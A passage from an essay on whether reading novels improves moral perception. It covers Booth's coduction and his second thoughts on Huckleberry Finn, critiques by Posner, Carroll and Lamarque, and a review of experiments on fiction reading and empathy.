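In his final chapter, Booth returns to the novel Moses had refused to teach, beginning with a scene he had always admired. Huck, who has been taught that stealing slaves leads to hell, writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim on the raft, standing Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep. He decides he will go to hell, and tears up the letter. Booth sees this as one of literature's great confrontations between a misguided principle and "concrete, lived experience". McDowell or Nussbaum could have used the same scene, since Huck has no argument against the rule but breaks it because he sees Jim clearly.

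The trouble starts in the last ten chapters or so. A farmer has locked Jim in a hut, and Tom Sawyer arrives. Tom knows that Jim's owner has died and freed him in her will, but he doesn't tell Huck or Jim. For weeks he stages an escape copied from adventure stories, filling the hut with rats and snakes and making Jim carve inscriptions on a grindstone. Jim puts up with it. He later gives up his chance of freedom to help Tom, who has been shot in the leg, and at the end he is delighted when Tom pays him forty dollars for being such a patient prisoner.

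Booth sets out the objections of the critics Rhett Jones and Julius Lester, who say that Twain makes Jim pathetic, uses him as a prop, and then excuses Tom for a cruel trick. Booth's own account of desire makes their objections more serious. A reader who has spent most of the novel wanting Jim to be free now has a reason to want the escape to take longer, because a longer escape means more jokes.

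Booth then considers two defences of the novel. Perhaps Twain meant to portray a boy whose moral vision is profound but seriously flawed, in which case Huck's failure to stop Tom is part of the portrait. Or perhaps the ending represents what the United States did to freed slaves when Reconstruction collapsed after the Civil War. Each defence gives the novel a wiser implied author, but Booth rejects both because they require more work than most readers will do. It makes sense to consider this when choosing a book for a class, but it is less clear that the author is to blame. Booth says elsewhere that inexperienced readers who take *Gulliver's Travels* for an adventure story would break Swift's heart, and he does not think any less of Swift for it.

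In the end Booth agrees only partly with Moses, but he does not return to his old opinion. He thinks the novel opened a lasting conversation about racism but also gives readers every invitation to "mis-educate" themselves. He reports "a distressing disparity" between the force of his objections and his continuing love for the book.

Booth calls the way he reached this judgement coduction, from the Latin for "together" and "to lead". A reader who coduces judges a work by comparing their experience of it with their experience of similar works and with the judgements of other "more or less qualified" readers, and gives reasons that those readers can answer. If Booth had instead deduced that the novel is bad because it contains a racist assumption, he would have left out the torn letter and could not have explained why he still loved the book.

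Booth at first admired *Huckleberry Finn* without misgivings. He later revised his judgement, and he credits a discussion that began with Moses and continued with Jones and Lester. He says his new questions were of a kind that "Twain and I alone together could never have managed". For comparison, he re-examined other old favourites in the same way. He decided that misogyny lessened Rabelais, but that Jane Austen's *Emma* survived the complaint that its brilliant heroine has to learn to recognise male superiority.

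### Friends who cannot answer

Aristotle would have disagreed with Booth that a novel can be a friend. He says nobody is friends with wine, because wine cannot love us back and it would be ridiculous to wish it well. Friends must wish each other well, and each must know that the other does. Tyler has never heard of most of her readers, and their thoughts while reading cannot change what she wrote. A real friend would choose another subject when talking to someone recently bereaved, but the next chapter of Tyler's novel is the same for every reader.

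Booth can reply that the implied author is a person, or at least a version of one, and that a person can wish strangers well. A doctor who writes a careful leaflet for patients shows them goodwill, although she will never meet most of them. This is a fair answer to half of Aristotle's objection, but the goodwill goes only one way. A reader can be grateful to Tyler but cannot comfort her or tell her she is wrong. Booth also describes stories as gifts, which may be a more accurate comparison, because people can accept a gift from a stranger and still ask what the giver wanted.

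*Reading for Life*, Nussbaum's (1988) review of Booth's book, suggests that a book is sometimes more like a lover than a friend. The title recalls David Copperfield, who as an unhappy boy sits on his bed "reading as if for life". Her comparison suits readers who surrender to a book before they know whether its author deserves their trust. Booth himself says that if we can no longer succumb to a character, we are "dead on our feet". He was once repelled by D. H. Lawrence, and in explaining his change of heart he writes that "Lawrence has won me". The hostile reviewer complains that, despite Booth's close argument, it remains mysterious how this happened.

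The comparison with love has its own limits, since a reader can love both Lawrence and Austen without betraying either. But it makes Booth's position harder to defend, because he wants readers to ask whether the implied author wishes them well, and someone in love has trouble asking that. It also explains why Booth needed other people to tell him what was wrong with a book he had loved for years.

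### Bad company

If books are like friends, bad ones ought to do harm. In *Rhetoric and Pluralism*, a collection of essays on Booth edited by Antczak (1995), Monica Johnstone tests this idea on Jean Genet's novel *Querelle*. Querelle is a sailor who murders, steals, deals drugs and betrays people, and the narrator approves of him. Johnstone looked throughout the novel for an implied author who disagreed with the narrator, as Twain disagrees with Huck, and found none. Genet even has his narrator admit to the seductive tricks in his opening paragraphs. Johnstone concludes that readers who keep reading become voyeurs, if not accomplices.

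Johnstone first tries Richard Weaver's older rules, which require a speaker to seek agreement with listeners and treat them as equals. Genet fails all of them, and she learns little else from applying them. To answer Booth's questions, such as whether she is willing to be the person this storyteller wants her to be, she has to work out how Genet draws her in. She decides that he is no friend. "Genet intends me no good," she writes, "but reading *Querelle* does me some good." She finds that after *Querelle* she notices the values in other novels, which she had overlooked because they were closer to her own.

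Booth says that every story, good or bad, gives readers practice in judging moral qualities "from potentially misleading signs". This brings him close to Nussbaum, because he is describing practice in perception, and a treacherous narrator may provide more of it than a kind one. He advises readers to open themselves to authors who look dangerous and to drop them if they prove harmful, but he thinks refusing all such authors is the greater danger.

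But Johnstone was an experienced critic who came to Genet with a list of questions. Donley (1998), who summarises *The Company We Keep* for a database on literature and medicine, says Booth expects serious harm when people sink into an "unrelieved hot bath" of one kind of story, such as stories of racial superiority. Such readers have nothing to compare the stories with. Moses's students were between these readers and Johnstone. They had a teacher to help them, but they also had classmates and a syllabus that treated the book as a masterpiece.

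### Booth's reply to his critics

In "Why Ethical Criticism Can Never Be Simple", Booth answers two groups of opponents. One group thinks ethical judgement has nothing to do with literature as art, and some of them had attacked him for criticising Rabelais's sexism. The other thinks that such judgements are only personal opinions. (He mentions in passing his dispute with Posner.)

Booth answers the first group that different kinds of fiction invite different kinds of judgement. He borrows three kinds of fiction from his friend Sheldon Sacks: satire, apologue and action. Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a satire, and a critic who discussed its plot without mentioning what it attacks would have missed the point. An apologue is a story that exists to explore an idea, and Booth puts Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in this class. In an action, such as a novel by Austen or Agatha Christie, everything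 serves the reader's involvement with the characters and what happens to them. A novelist writing an action can reasonably be annoyed by a critic who interrupts to ask whether the story is good for anyone. Booth thinks the critic may still ask, but must do it differently.

Booth is most interested in novels whose plots are conflicts between moral positions that a reader could defend. In Henry James's *The Wings of the Dove*, Kate Croy persuades the man she loves to court a dying heiress for her money. James leaves no doubt that the scheme is wrong, but he also makes Kate admirable. Booth says that a critic who praises the novel's artistry without mentioning how James combines the two has missed what the artistry achieves.

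Booth concedes to the second group that ethical criticism will never produce conclusions as secure as the fact that it rained in New York yesterday, and he suspects that nobody will ever prove how stories affect conduct. But he reports that almost every adult he asks can name a book that changed their life. One regretted reading Kerouac's *On the Road* at sixteen and spending a destructive year imitating it. Another said that Tolstoy's *Resurrection* ended twenty years of atheism. These answers show that people believe stories changed them, but they don't prove it, because a sixteen-year-old who picks up *On the Road* may already want to leave home.

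Booth's better argument is that people who disagree seriously about a novel usually learn something. Each side finds it has overlooked something in the book or in its own values. He thinks what they learn can deserve to be called knowledge, though he calls the word treacherous.

### Who counts as qualified

This kind of discussion can correct only the mistakes that a participant can notice. In 1963, nearly all of Booth's colleagues would have confirmed his experience of *Huckleberry Finn*. Moses was the exception, and Booth thought at the time that Moses could not read properly. By that standard Moses was not a qualified reader, so coduction as Booth defines it would have given his colleagues an excuse to ignore Moses. The University of Waterloo guide similarly criticizes Booth for listening mainly to "responsible" critics and never explaining who decides which critics those are.

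Danilovich objects more generally that Booth and other early ethical critics wanted to make moral judgements about literature while rejecting the universal standards that could support them. Booth does leave each reader to decide which stories to embrace. But he also says he was wrong about Moses, and he can hardly mean only that his taste has changed.

Eugene Goodheart, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, says that what Booth calls ethical, others might call ideological. If so, coduction might only reflect which side has more influence in a university at the time. Booth has a reply to anyone who says that argument is nothing but power. If there are good reasons to believe that claim, then reasons count for something, and if the claim is just another use of power, no one has a reason to believe it. This shows that reasons can matter, but not that they changed Booth's mind.

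Like Murdoch's M, who had to overcome her jealousy, Booth can point out that his new view went against his inclinations, since he loved *Huckleberry Finn* and still does. But his surroundings had also changed. Goodheart observes that by the late 1980s nobody teaching literature could simply appeal to objectivity as Booth's colleagues had, and that race and gender had become central to criticism. Booth's second thoughts about Twain were much more welcome in 1988 than Moses's had been in 1963. Readers who have followed Booth's arguments also don't all agree with him. The Los Angeles Times reviewer admired Booth's book and accepted its verdict on Austen, but rejected its verdict on Rabelais and had strong reservations about its verdict on Twain.

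## What the reader is supposed to acquire

Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth all think a good novel can leave its reader better off, but they disagree about what the reader gains. There are at least six candidates, and a person can have almost any of them without the others. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what each would enable a person to do. Suppose Ruth's party had more guests, all keen readers, and each had gained something different from novels.

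### Six possible gains

One guest has acquired true beliefs about people. She knows that people whose marriages are ending often say they are fine, and she would guess what was wrong if you described Ruth's evening to her. She might still talk to Ruth for an hour without connecting any of this with the woman in front of her.

Another guest has a finer vocabulary of thick concepts. When Ruth changes the subject at the mention of her husband, someone who had only the word "cold" would think her cold. This guest can also ask whether she is being discreet, or loyal. He doesn't need to know more facts than the others. Jamieson borrows a comparison from Cavell, the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. When a friend tells someone who has only seen the rabbit that the ears are also a bill, she learns nothing new about the lines on the paper, but she can now see the duck.

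A guest who is good at noticing sees the coat before anyone points it out, even if he has no general views about marriage and no good word for how Ruth is behaving.

The motive to look fairly, setting aside one's own wishes, makes a difference only when looking is unwelcome. Suppose a guest has envied Ruth for years and likes the idea that she is sulking because the party is for somebody else. If he has this motive, he will ask himself whether the idea is true instead of simply enjoying it.

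Acquaintance means knowing how a situation feels from inside. A guest who has it could tell which well-meant remarks would hurt a woman whose husband has just left. Posner grants readers this much, and explains why they might need a novel for it. People can usually pass on an idea more or less intact, but describing a pain, in however much detail, will not make a listener feel it. Posner thinks *King Lear* gives its audience some approximation of how a failing king feels, and of how the evil daughters feel.

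Finally, a reader may gain only time well spent, with no lasting effect. Two guests might behave identically at a party, although one spent the previous evening reading *Middlemarch* and the other reading insults on the internet. On this view, the first still had the better evening because of what she was thinking and wanting while she read.

### What each writer claims

The table shows how much weight each writer gives to each gain. Murdoch's column is the least certain, because she says little about readers.

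| Possible gain | Murdoch | Nussbaum | Booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs about people | A result of attention | Secondary | Secondary |
| Finer vocabulary | Central | Little said | Little said |
| Skill of noticing | Only with the motive | Central | Some weight |
| Motive to look fairly | Central | Some weight | Some, as a desire for better desires |
| Acquaintance from inside | Little said | Central in *Poetic Justice* | Some weight |
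| Time well spent | Implied | Yes | Central |

Murdoch, quoted by Jamieson, calls the refining of our concepts both a "symptom and an instrument" of moral learning. She also says that attention "is rewarded by a knowledge of reality", so attention leads to true beliefs. But she defines attention as a just and loving gaze, so noticing counts as attention only when the motive is just and loving. Someone who noticed everything about a daughter-in-law in order to embarrass her at dinner would not be attending to her in Murdoch's sense.

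Nussbaum says that readers of James are "developing and exercising moral faculties of perception and emotion". On this view, readers acquire an ability to notice, and feeling is part of that ability. She also describes the reader's acts of attention as "themselves part of a well-lived ethical life", which could be true even if the reader forgot the book a week later. She gives less reason to think that readers acquire a motive to act well, since a novel that frees them from temptation for a while does not obviously teach them to resist it. The compassion she hopes for in *Poetic Justice* is a motive, but a compassionate person may still be unfair to whoever caused the suffering.

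The University of California Press gives the central question of Booth's book as "Who am I, during the hours of reading or listening?" Kirkus Reviews quotes his praise for books that give him "a richer and fuller life than I could manage on my own". Both remarks are about the time he spends reading, whatever happens afterwards. The same reasoning applies to bad books. In Antczak's collection, Monica Johnstone says that readers of Genet's *Querelle* have lived in a world of violence for at least as long as they spend reading it. Booth also thinks the effects continue after reading, and Johnstone quotes his warning that we "underestimate the extent to which we take in the values of what we read".

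### Madame Merle

Madame Merle, in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady* (1881), has nearly everything on the list except the motive. She is a very charming older woman who befriends Isabel Archer, a young American in Europe who has inherited a fortune. She steers Isabel towards Gilbert Osmond, a poor man with exquisite taste. Isabel does not know that Osmond used to be Madame Merle's lover, or that his daughter is also Madame Merle's and would benefit from the money. Madame Merle tells Osmond that she does not pretend to know what people are meant for. "I only know what I can do with them," she says. She judges correctly that Isabel will like him, but the marriage makes Isabel miserable.

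Admirers of Murdoch will probably reply that Madame Merle does not really see Isabel. This could be a discovery about manipulators, or it could follow from how Murdoch's admirers use the word "see". If it is a discovery, there should be something Madame Merle gets wrong about Isabel because she is using her.

Evidence that Madame Merle fails to understand Isabel is surprisingly hard to find. She sees the harm she is doing, since before the marriage she tells Osmond that she is frightened at "the abyss into which I shall have cast her". She miscalculates later, when she hopes that Isabel will help to marry Osmond's daughter to an English lord. Alone after a bitter conversation with Osmond, she wonders aloud whether she has been so vile for nothing. That shows the plan failed, but it is weaker evidence that she misunderstood Isabel when she made it.

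Isabel's cousin Ralph Touchett makes the comparison worse for Murdoch. Ralph loves Isabel and wants nothing from her. He persuades his dying father to leave her money so that she can live as she likes, and when his father warns him about fortune-hunters, he says he thinks the risk is small. He later sees what Osmond is and tells her so. But he was wrong about what the money would do to her life, and Madame Merle, who was using her, was closer to the truth. Isabel is generous and has read a great deal, yet she begins to suspect something only after several years, when she walks into a room and finds Osmond sitting while Madame Merle stands.

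The more modest claim that a manipulator's knowledge of a person probably has gaps might count as a discovery. Manipulators have a strong reason to be accurate about whatever affects their plans, but little reason to look at anything else. Madame Merle would have no use for what Isabel thinks about on a walk alone, unless it concerned Osmond. But busy people with good intentions also have many gaps in their knowledge of others.

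McDowell could say that a person who is not moved by someone's need has at best a clouded view of it. Madame Merle sees that she will ruin a friend's life, is frightened, and carries on. But the only evidence that her view is clouded is that she carries on, which is what the clouding was supposed to explain. Nussbaum can similarly deny that Madame Merle perceives what she is doing, because perception in Nussbaum's sense includes responding with the right feelings, and a brief fright is not the right response to ruining a friend's life.

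So the reply is mostly a definition. It is still a useful one, since English already has "shrewdness" for what Madame Merle has, and Murdoch can reserve "attention" for something better. But the definition makes the case for novels harder to make. If attention includes the motive, a novel that exercises attention must also exercise the motive, and readers of *The Portrait of a Lady* have no designs on Isabel's money to overcome. If attention means only sharp and sensitive noticing, it is much easier to believe that James's readers practise it, but Madame Merle is already very good at it.

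### The demagogue

Posner doubts that understanding people makes anyone good. He is thinking partly of politicians, and writes that "great demagogues understand people all too well." He thinks Nussbaum is repeating Socrates's claim that people do wrong only because they do not know what is right, and he sees no support for it. He also says that "empathy is amoral", because the mind a reader learns to inhabit may belong to Macbeth or to a torturer. One of his examples is a novel by Richard Hughes that takes readers into the mind of Hitler.

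Madame Merle has to know one young woman very well, whereas the demagogue addresses thousands of strangers and needs to know what they have in common. He might need to know how it feels to lose work that one was proud of and to suspect that people in the capital are laughing about it. He may be quite bad at noticing anything about an individual listener, so his example is only a weak objection to what Nussbaum says about Maggie and her father on the bench. It is a much stronger objection to *Poetic Justice*, where Nussbaum wants readers to learn how life feels to people in a certain position in society, because a demagogue can use that knowledge as well as a judge can.

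Nussbaum answers this in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). She agrees that a sadist may have a good deal of empathy and use it to hurt people, but compassion, as she understands it, requires judging that the other person's suffering is bad and that it matters to one's own aims. The distinction is reasonable, and the demagogue lacks compassion by this definition. But a reader can arrive at that judgement only if she already cares about such people or the novel brings her to care, so Nussbaum still needs to explain where the motive comes from.

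There is some tension in Posner's position too. He says that nobody gets reliable practical tips from literature, but in the next paragraph he says that reading fiction may make us better at manipulating people, because it teaches us to understand "the naive and vulnerable, the good, the generous". If a swindler can learn from Dickens how generous people think, a nurse can too. Posner has in effect conceded that novels can improve a reader's beliefs about people and perhaps her skill in dealing with them. He disagrees with Nussbaum mainly about how the reader will want to use what she has learned.

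### A kind man who does not read

Joe Gargery, the blacksmith in Dickens's *Great Expectations*, says he is fond of reading, but he can pick out only the J and the O of his own name. When he visits Pip, the boy he helped to bring up, who is now a gentleman in London, he soon sees that Pip is ashamed of him. He takes the blame, says that they should not be together in London, and goes home. Years later he nurses Pip through a serious illness, pays Pip's debt, and leaves early one morning before Pip can feel awkward about it.

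Joe notices what matters and has the motive to an unusual degree, but his vocabulary is very small. Dickens invented him, but most people have met someone like him, and Murdoch would not have been surprised. At the start of *The Idea of Perfection*, she lists facts that philosophers forget, including that "an unexamined life can be virtuous". In a passage reproduced by the Aspen Institute, she names only two places where virtue plainly shines, "great art" and "humble people who serve others".

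None of the three writers says that people need novels in order to be good. Nussbaum comes closest, in a sentence that Posner quotes, where she says that reading novels develops moral capacities "without which citizens will not succeed" in putting any moral or political theory into practice. But this says only that citizens need the capacities, which Joe in *Great Expectations* acquired without novels. Joe also raises a difficulty for Murdoch's emphasis on vocabulary, because he seems to understand Pip's shame perfectly well without any fine words for it. Perhaps he has the concepts and cannot express them, but in that case a reader who learns the words may have gained less than she thinks.

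### The lecturer and his wife

A lecturer teaches *Middlemarch* every spring. He explains very well how Casaubon's fear of failure makes him cruel to Dorothea, and his students leave feeling sorry for both. He has not noticed that his own wife stopped playing the piano in November.

He clearly has some of the six gains, but it is not obvious which one he is missing. Suppose a friend tells him to spend one evening paying proper attention to his wife. If he then sees at once that something is wrong, he had the skill all along and lacked the motive to use it. If he tries hard and still sees nothing, he was probably skilled only at understanding descriptions in which George Eliot had already picked out what mattered. The first result would count against the idea that novels supply a motive, and the second would count against the idea that they train noticing. A missing motive would be hard to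 detect in studies of readers, which usually measure what people can do when an experimenter asks them.

Jamieson finds another possibility in Cavell's account of *A Doll's House*. Nora tells her husband, Torvald, that in eight years they have never exchanged a serious word on a serious subject. When she tries to explain why she is leaving, he accuses her of madness and calls her a "blind, incompetent child". Torvald could have looked at Nora for another eight years without learning much, because he does not think she has anything to teach him. Cavell describes this as projecting one's own darkness on to the other person. The lecturer may have the same trouble. He is happy to let George Eliot correct him because he has admired her for thirty years. He would find it harder to accept a correction from someone he has stopped listening to, and reading gives him no practice at that.

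Posner gives a real case that is similar in some ways. He considers Oliver Wendell Holmes probably the best-read judge in the history of the Supreme Court, and Holmes's reading included Jane Austen. Yet Holmes upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people the state considered unfit, writing that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". His case shows that a widely read person can be very harsh, but it does not show what he would have been like without the books.

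Booth could say that the lecturer's hours with *Middlemarch* were still well spent, whatever he failed to notice afterwards. His wife might disagree, because he could have spent some of those hours with her. So even on Booth's view, we can't judge the reading only by how good the book's company was, since time spent with a book is usually time away from other people.

### Knowledge the reader already had

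The American philosopher Noël Carroll thinks that fiction seldom teaches people new moral truths. In "Art, Narrative, and Moral Understanding" (1998), he argues that stories clarify moral knowledge the audience already has. In a survey published in 2000, which Levine discusses, he remarks that people went on judging art ethically during the decades when philosophers of art had more or less stopped writing about such judgments.

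Carroll begins by observing that every author leaves a great deal unsaid and relies on the audience to fill it in, partly with their moral beliefs. Someone who saw nothing wrong with starving children could not make sense of *Oliver Twist*, so the novel cannot be what taught its readers that this is wrong. But people often hold a principle without connecting it to the cases it covers. One of Carroll's examples is Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun* (1959), about a Black family in Chicago who want to buy a house in a white neighbourhood. White theatregoers already believed that all people deserve equal treatment, and the play could show them that this belief applied to families like the one on stage.

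The guest at Ruth's party failed in a similar way when he never saw that his rule about friends applied. Carroll can therefore say that readers acquire something like the skill of noticing without accepting McDowell's view that morality has no code. Carroll's account also explains why people who say a novel taught them something often cannot name a new belief it gave them.

It is less clear that clarification makes anyone better. Posner has a similar view, without the moral conclusion. He thinks Donne's love poems will not persuade you that love is the most important thing in the world, but they may make you realise that you already think so. He adds that you may also discover that you revel in Yeats's lines in praise of war. If stories clarify whatever convictions their readers bring, they can also clarify a reader's contempt for foreigners.

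Carroll may also distinguish too sharply between clarifying and learning. A woman might leave Hansberry's play realising for the first time that people on her street have been treating their new neighbours unjustly. She already had all the principles she needed to reach that belief, but the belief is new, so she has learned something about her street.

### Value without truth

Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen, in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994), deny that literature owes its value to any truths it conveys. They call this a "no-truth" theory. Lamarque admits in an interview, *Literature and the Nugget of Knowledge* (Cools and Verheyen 2019), that the name is provocative. He thinks it would be absurd to deny that people pick up facts from novels, such as facts about places and etiquette. But he holds that neither these facts nor the deeper truths about human nature that readers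 believe they have found make a novel good as literature.

One argument for this is that the deeper truths look poor when anyone writes them down. The philosopher Jerome Stolnitz said the truth in *Pride and Prejudice* is that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart, but nobody needs to read Jane Austen to learn that. More interesting lessons tend to be unreliable. In response to the idea that *King Lear* teaches old people not to put themselves in their children's power, Posner points out that old people who keep control of their money attract swindlers.

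Lamarque also thinks that a work's value can outlast its original purpose. Jacques-Louis David painted the murdered Marat as propaganda for the French Revolution, and the picture was hidden when the revolutionaries fell from power. It is now in Brussels, where crowds come to see it though they have no wish to revive the Terror. Lamarque says literature offers "an enriched experience, a stretching of the imagination", which philosophy and psychology cannot replace.

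This argument most threatens the claim that readers gain true beliefs from literature, and Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth do not rely much on that claim. Booth could accept a good deal of the argument, although he would ask whether the experience was good for the reader. Lamarque also resists the idea that literature's main value lies in improving people's moral thinking, which does count against Nussbaum if she means that training perception is what makes James a great novelist. But novels could still train perception even if their literary value lies elsewhere, just as someone who walks in the hills for the view also gets fitter. A critic can recommend novels for that training without claiming that it is what makes them great.

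The French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse took a position between these two. According to Fasula's *La philosophie de la littérature de Jacques Bouveresse*, he held that literature can give real knowledge, but of a practical kind. This avoids Stolnitz's objection, because practical knowledge nearly always sounds banal when put into words. People who can ride a bicycle know something, even if "Keep your weight over the pedals" sounds trivial. Fasula finds tensions in Bouveresse's talk of literary truth and prefers to follow Lamarque and Olsen. Fasula may be right about the word "truth", but a skill of noticing would still be worth having if we called it something else.

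*In Defense of Literary Truth* (Pitari, 2022) replies to Lamarque and Olsen that writers and readers plainly care about truth. Pitari cites W. H. Auden, who wrote "We must love one another or die", decided it was a lie because we die anyway, changed "or" to "and", and eventually gave up on the whole poem. The example shows that Auden cared about truth, but Lamarque could reply that readers still quote the line Auden thought was false.

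Another of Pitari's arguments is harder to answer. He says that readers can share another person's feelings through a book only if the book gets those feelings right. If so, truth matters a great deal to acquaintance, even though the reader may not be able to state what she has learned. But the readers who most need to learn from a novel what bereavement is like cannot check whether it is accurate. A novel that got grief wrong might move such a reader just as much, and leave her wrongly confident that she knew what to say to a bereaved friend.

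## Does attention practised on a page carry over to real people?

The fourth premise of the argument for novels is that the attention readers practise on a page lasts and carries over to real people. A reader who has learned from a novel what bereavement is like still has to recognise it in a colleague who says he is fine and wants to talk about football. There are two reasons to doubt the premise even before looking at any experiments. The novelist has already done much of the noticing, and the reader has nothing to lose by seeing the characters fairly.

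### Following someone else's noticing

Someone who reads many stories may learn little about noticing, just as a passenger can cross a city every day for years without learning the way. The writer has already chosen which details to include and how to describe them. A short story about Ruth's party might spend three hundred words on her, with one sentence mentioning that after an hour she still had her coat on. Almost every reader would notice the coat, but a guest at the party could have looked at thousands of other things, such as the host's new curtains or a man telling a long story in the corner. The wording also helps the reader interpret the coat, because "she still had her coat on" suggests that she may not stay, while "she wore a grey wool coat" doesn't.

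Some novelists leave more for the reader to work out. Jane Austen often uses free indirect style, in which the narration slips unannounced into a character's own words. When the narrator of *Emma* reports that Mr Elton is falling in love with Emma's friend Harriet, the opinion is Emma's, and it is wrong. A reader who takes it for the narrator's opinion makes the same mistake as Emma. Later, Frank Churchill asks about a neighbour's plan to buy a carriage. The plan was a secret, and he could only have heard of it from Jane Fairfax, supposedly a mere acquaintance. He says he must have dreamt it. Jane's talkative aunt, Miss Bates, then explains who knew about the plan, in the middle of a speech about several other things. Mr Knightley becomes suspicious, but many readers miss the clue because they have learned to skim Miss Bates's speeches.

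An unreliable narrator can demand even more attention. The butler in *The Remains of the Day* goes on serving his employer's guests on the night his father dies upstairs, and he tells readers nothing about how he feels. They have to notice what he leaves out, which is good practice for dealing with people who say they are fine when they aren't. But Ishiguro gives readers some help by having the employer remark that the butler looks as though he is crying.

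Readers of these novels do part of the sorting themselves. They have to treat a confident statement as one person's view and check it against other details. *The Golden Bowl* also leaves them to decide which facts about Charlotte should count most, which is close to what McDowell meant by salience, although James never tells them whether they decided well. But they can assume that anything on the page may matter, and they can go back and reread. On a second reading, they can see that nearly everything Miss Bates said was informative, which isn't true of most talkative people. Novels therefore seem better suited to training people to work out what a detail means than to pick it out in the first place.

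Practising attention on a page could still improve attention to real people. Some field guides for birdwatchers have arrows pointing to the marks that distinguish each species. A beginner who has studied one may start to see wing bars that she used to overlook, even though nothing points to them on a real bird. The comparison is a little too favourable to novels, because a wing bar identifies the same species wherever it appears, whereas a coat kept on indoors is only sometimes a sign of distress. Birdwatchers also go out with more experienced friends who tell them when they are wrong. So the objection is a reason to expect less carry-over from novels, but it can't show that there is none.

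### Nothing to lose

In the second chapter of *Sense and Sensibility*, John Dashwood has promised his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and he plans to give the sisters a thousand pounds each. His wife suggests this is too much. They agree on half, then consider an annuity for the mother, then an occasional present of fifty pounds, and finally decide that his father must have meant help with moving house and some fish and game in season. Each step sounds reasonable to him, but readers see at once that he is making excuses, and most find it very funny.

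Suppose one of these readers has to divide her mother's furniture with a sister who has less money. She wants to keep the piano, and she begins to think that her sister never really liked it and has no room for it anyway. Murdoch thought that people see badly mainly because their own wishes and anxieties get in the way. The reader hardly had to deal with these while she was reading Austen's chapter, because she had no stake in the story.

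Nussbaum counts the reader's lack of a stake as an advantage, and she has a point. It is very difficult to study self-deception while engaged in it, and a reader can follow John Dashwood's reasoning in detail because the money isn't hers. That helps her learn what fairness looks like, but Nussbaum's critics are right that reading does not test whether a person can be fair when they have something to lose.

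If the reader hears herself say that there is no room for the piano, and recognises the sort of thing John Dashwood says, then what she learned from the novel with nothing at stake has helped her when something was. Nussbaum's modest claim that readers can go on to aim at the virtues they have exercised requires something like this to happen fairly often. But having laughed at John Dashwood, the reader may also be surer than ever that she is nothing like him.

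### Experiments on readers

In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction became slightly better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. They used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a set of 36 photographs of actors, cropped to the area around the eyes. For each photograph, the participant chooses which of four words, such as "joking", "insisting", "amused" and "relaxed", best describes what the person is feeling or thinking. Two other teams, one led by Maria Eugenia Panero and the other by Dalya Samur, tried to repeat the result and could not.

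Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined the results of 14 studies, published and unpublished, that had randomly assigned people to read fiction, nonfiction or nothing. In total, 1,615 participants read fiction and 1,843 did not. The fiction readers scored 0.15 of a standard deviation higher on tests of understanding or sharing other people's feelings. At that difference, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 54 times in 100. For the eyes test alone the difference was 0.13, and the margin of error included zero. Leaving out any one of four studies, including Kidd and Castano's, made the overall result narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

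An effect this small is hard to detect. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculate that a simple experiment with two groups would need 1,102 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Panero's team had one of the largest samples in this field, with 342 people reading fiction and 189 in the comparison group, but that is only about half the number required. A single study therefore proves little, whether or not it finds the effect.

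In *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024) combined 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants, having registered their methods in advance. They found that reading fiction had an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations. Part of this seems to come from reading of any kind, because the benefit was 0.23 compared with reading nothing but only 0.10 compared with reading nonfiction. The table gives some of their other results, each with the range in which the true value plausibly lies.

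| What the researchers compared | Benefit of reading fiction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, including the eyes test | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Understanding mental states | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Judgements about other social groups | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| All outcomes, published studies | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| All outcomes, unpublished studies | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

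The result for moral cognition could easily be zero, although it was not reliably smaller than the result for empathy. The difference between published and unpublished studies narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is still worrying because researchers who find nothing often don't publish. Other checks showed no clear sign of publication bias.

Wimmer and colleagues also tested whether reading works by practice. If it does, longer texts should help more, but they did not. The benefit may instead be priming, a readiness to think about other minds that fades once the story is over. But most of the texts had between 1,500 and 6,000 words, which is less than an hour's reading, so the experiments provide very little evidence about the effect of spending a month reading *Middlemarch*.

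In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a larger amount of reading. They assigned young adults to read literary short stories and novellas, to read nonfiction mostly about natural science, or to do no reading for pleasure. The two reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or about fifteen hours in all. Among the 210 people with complete results, the fiction readers did no better than the others in understanding minds, in empathy or in their social lives. The nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than the people who did no pleasure reading. With around 70 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference as small as 0.15, but its result counts against the hope that a few weeks of good fiction would produce a much bigger improvement than a single story.

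### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments measured moral attention. The eyes test shows only the eyes and supplies four words to choose from, so the psychologist has done even more of the noticing than a novelist would. Murdoch's M had to find the word "spontaneous" for herself. There is also no reason to think M would have scored badly while she still despised D, since she could have been excellent at reading strangers' expressions, and Madame Merle would presumably have scored very well even while she was manipulating Isabel.

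The empathy questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and someone who disregards his wife's feelings may sincerely report that he often has tender feelings for the less fortunate. One part of the questionnaire that Dodell-Feder and colleagues used covers whether people get involved with the feelings of characters in novels, so a higher score on that part might only mean that someone has been enjoying novels.

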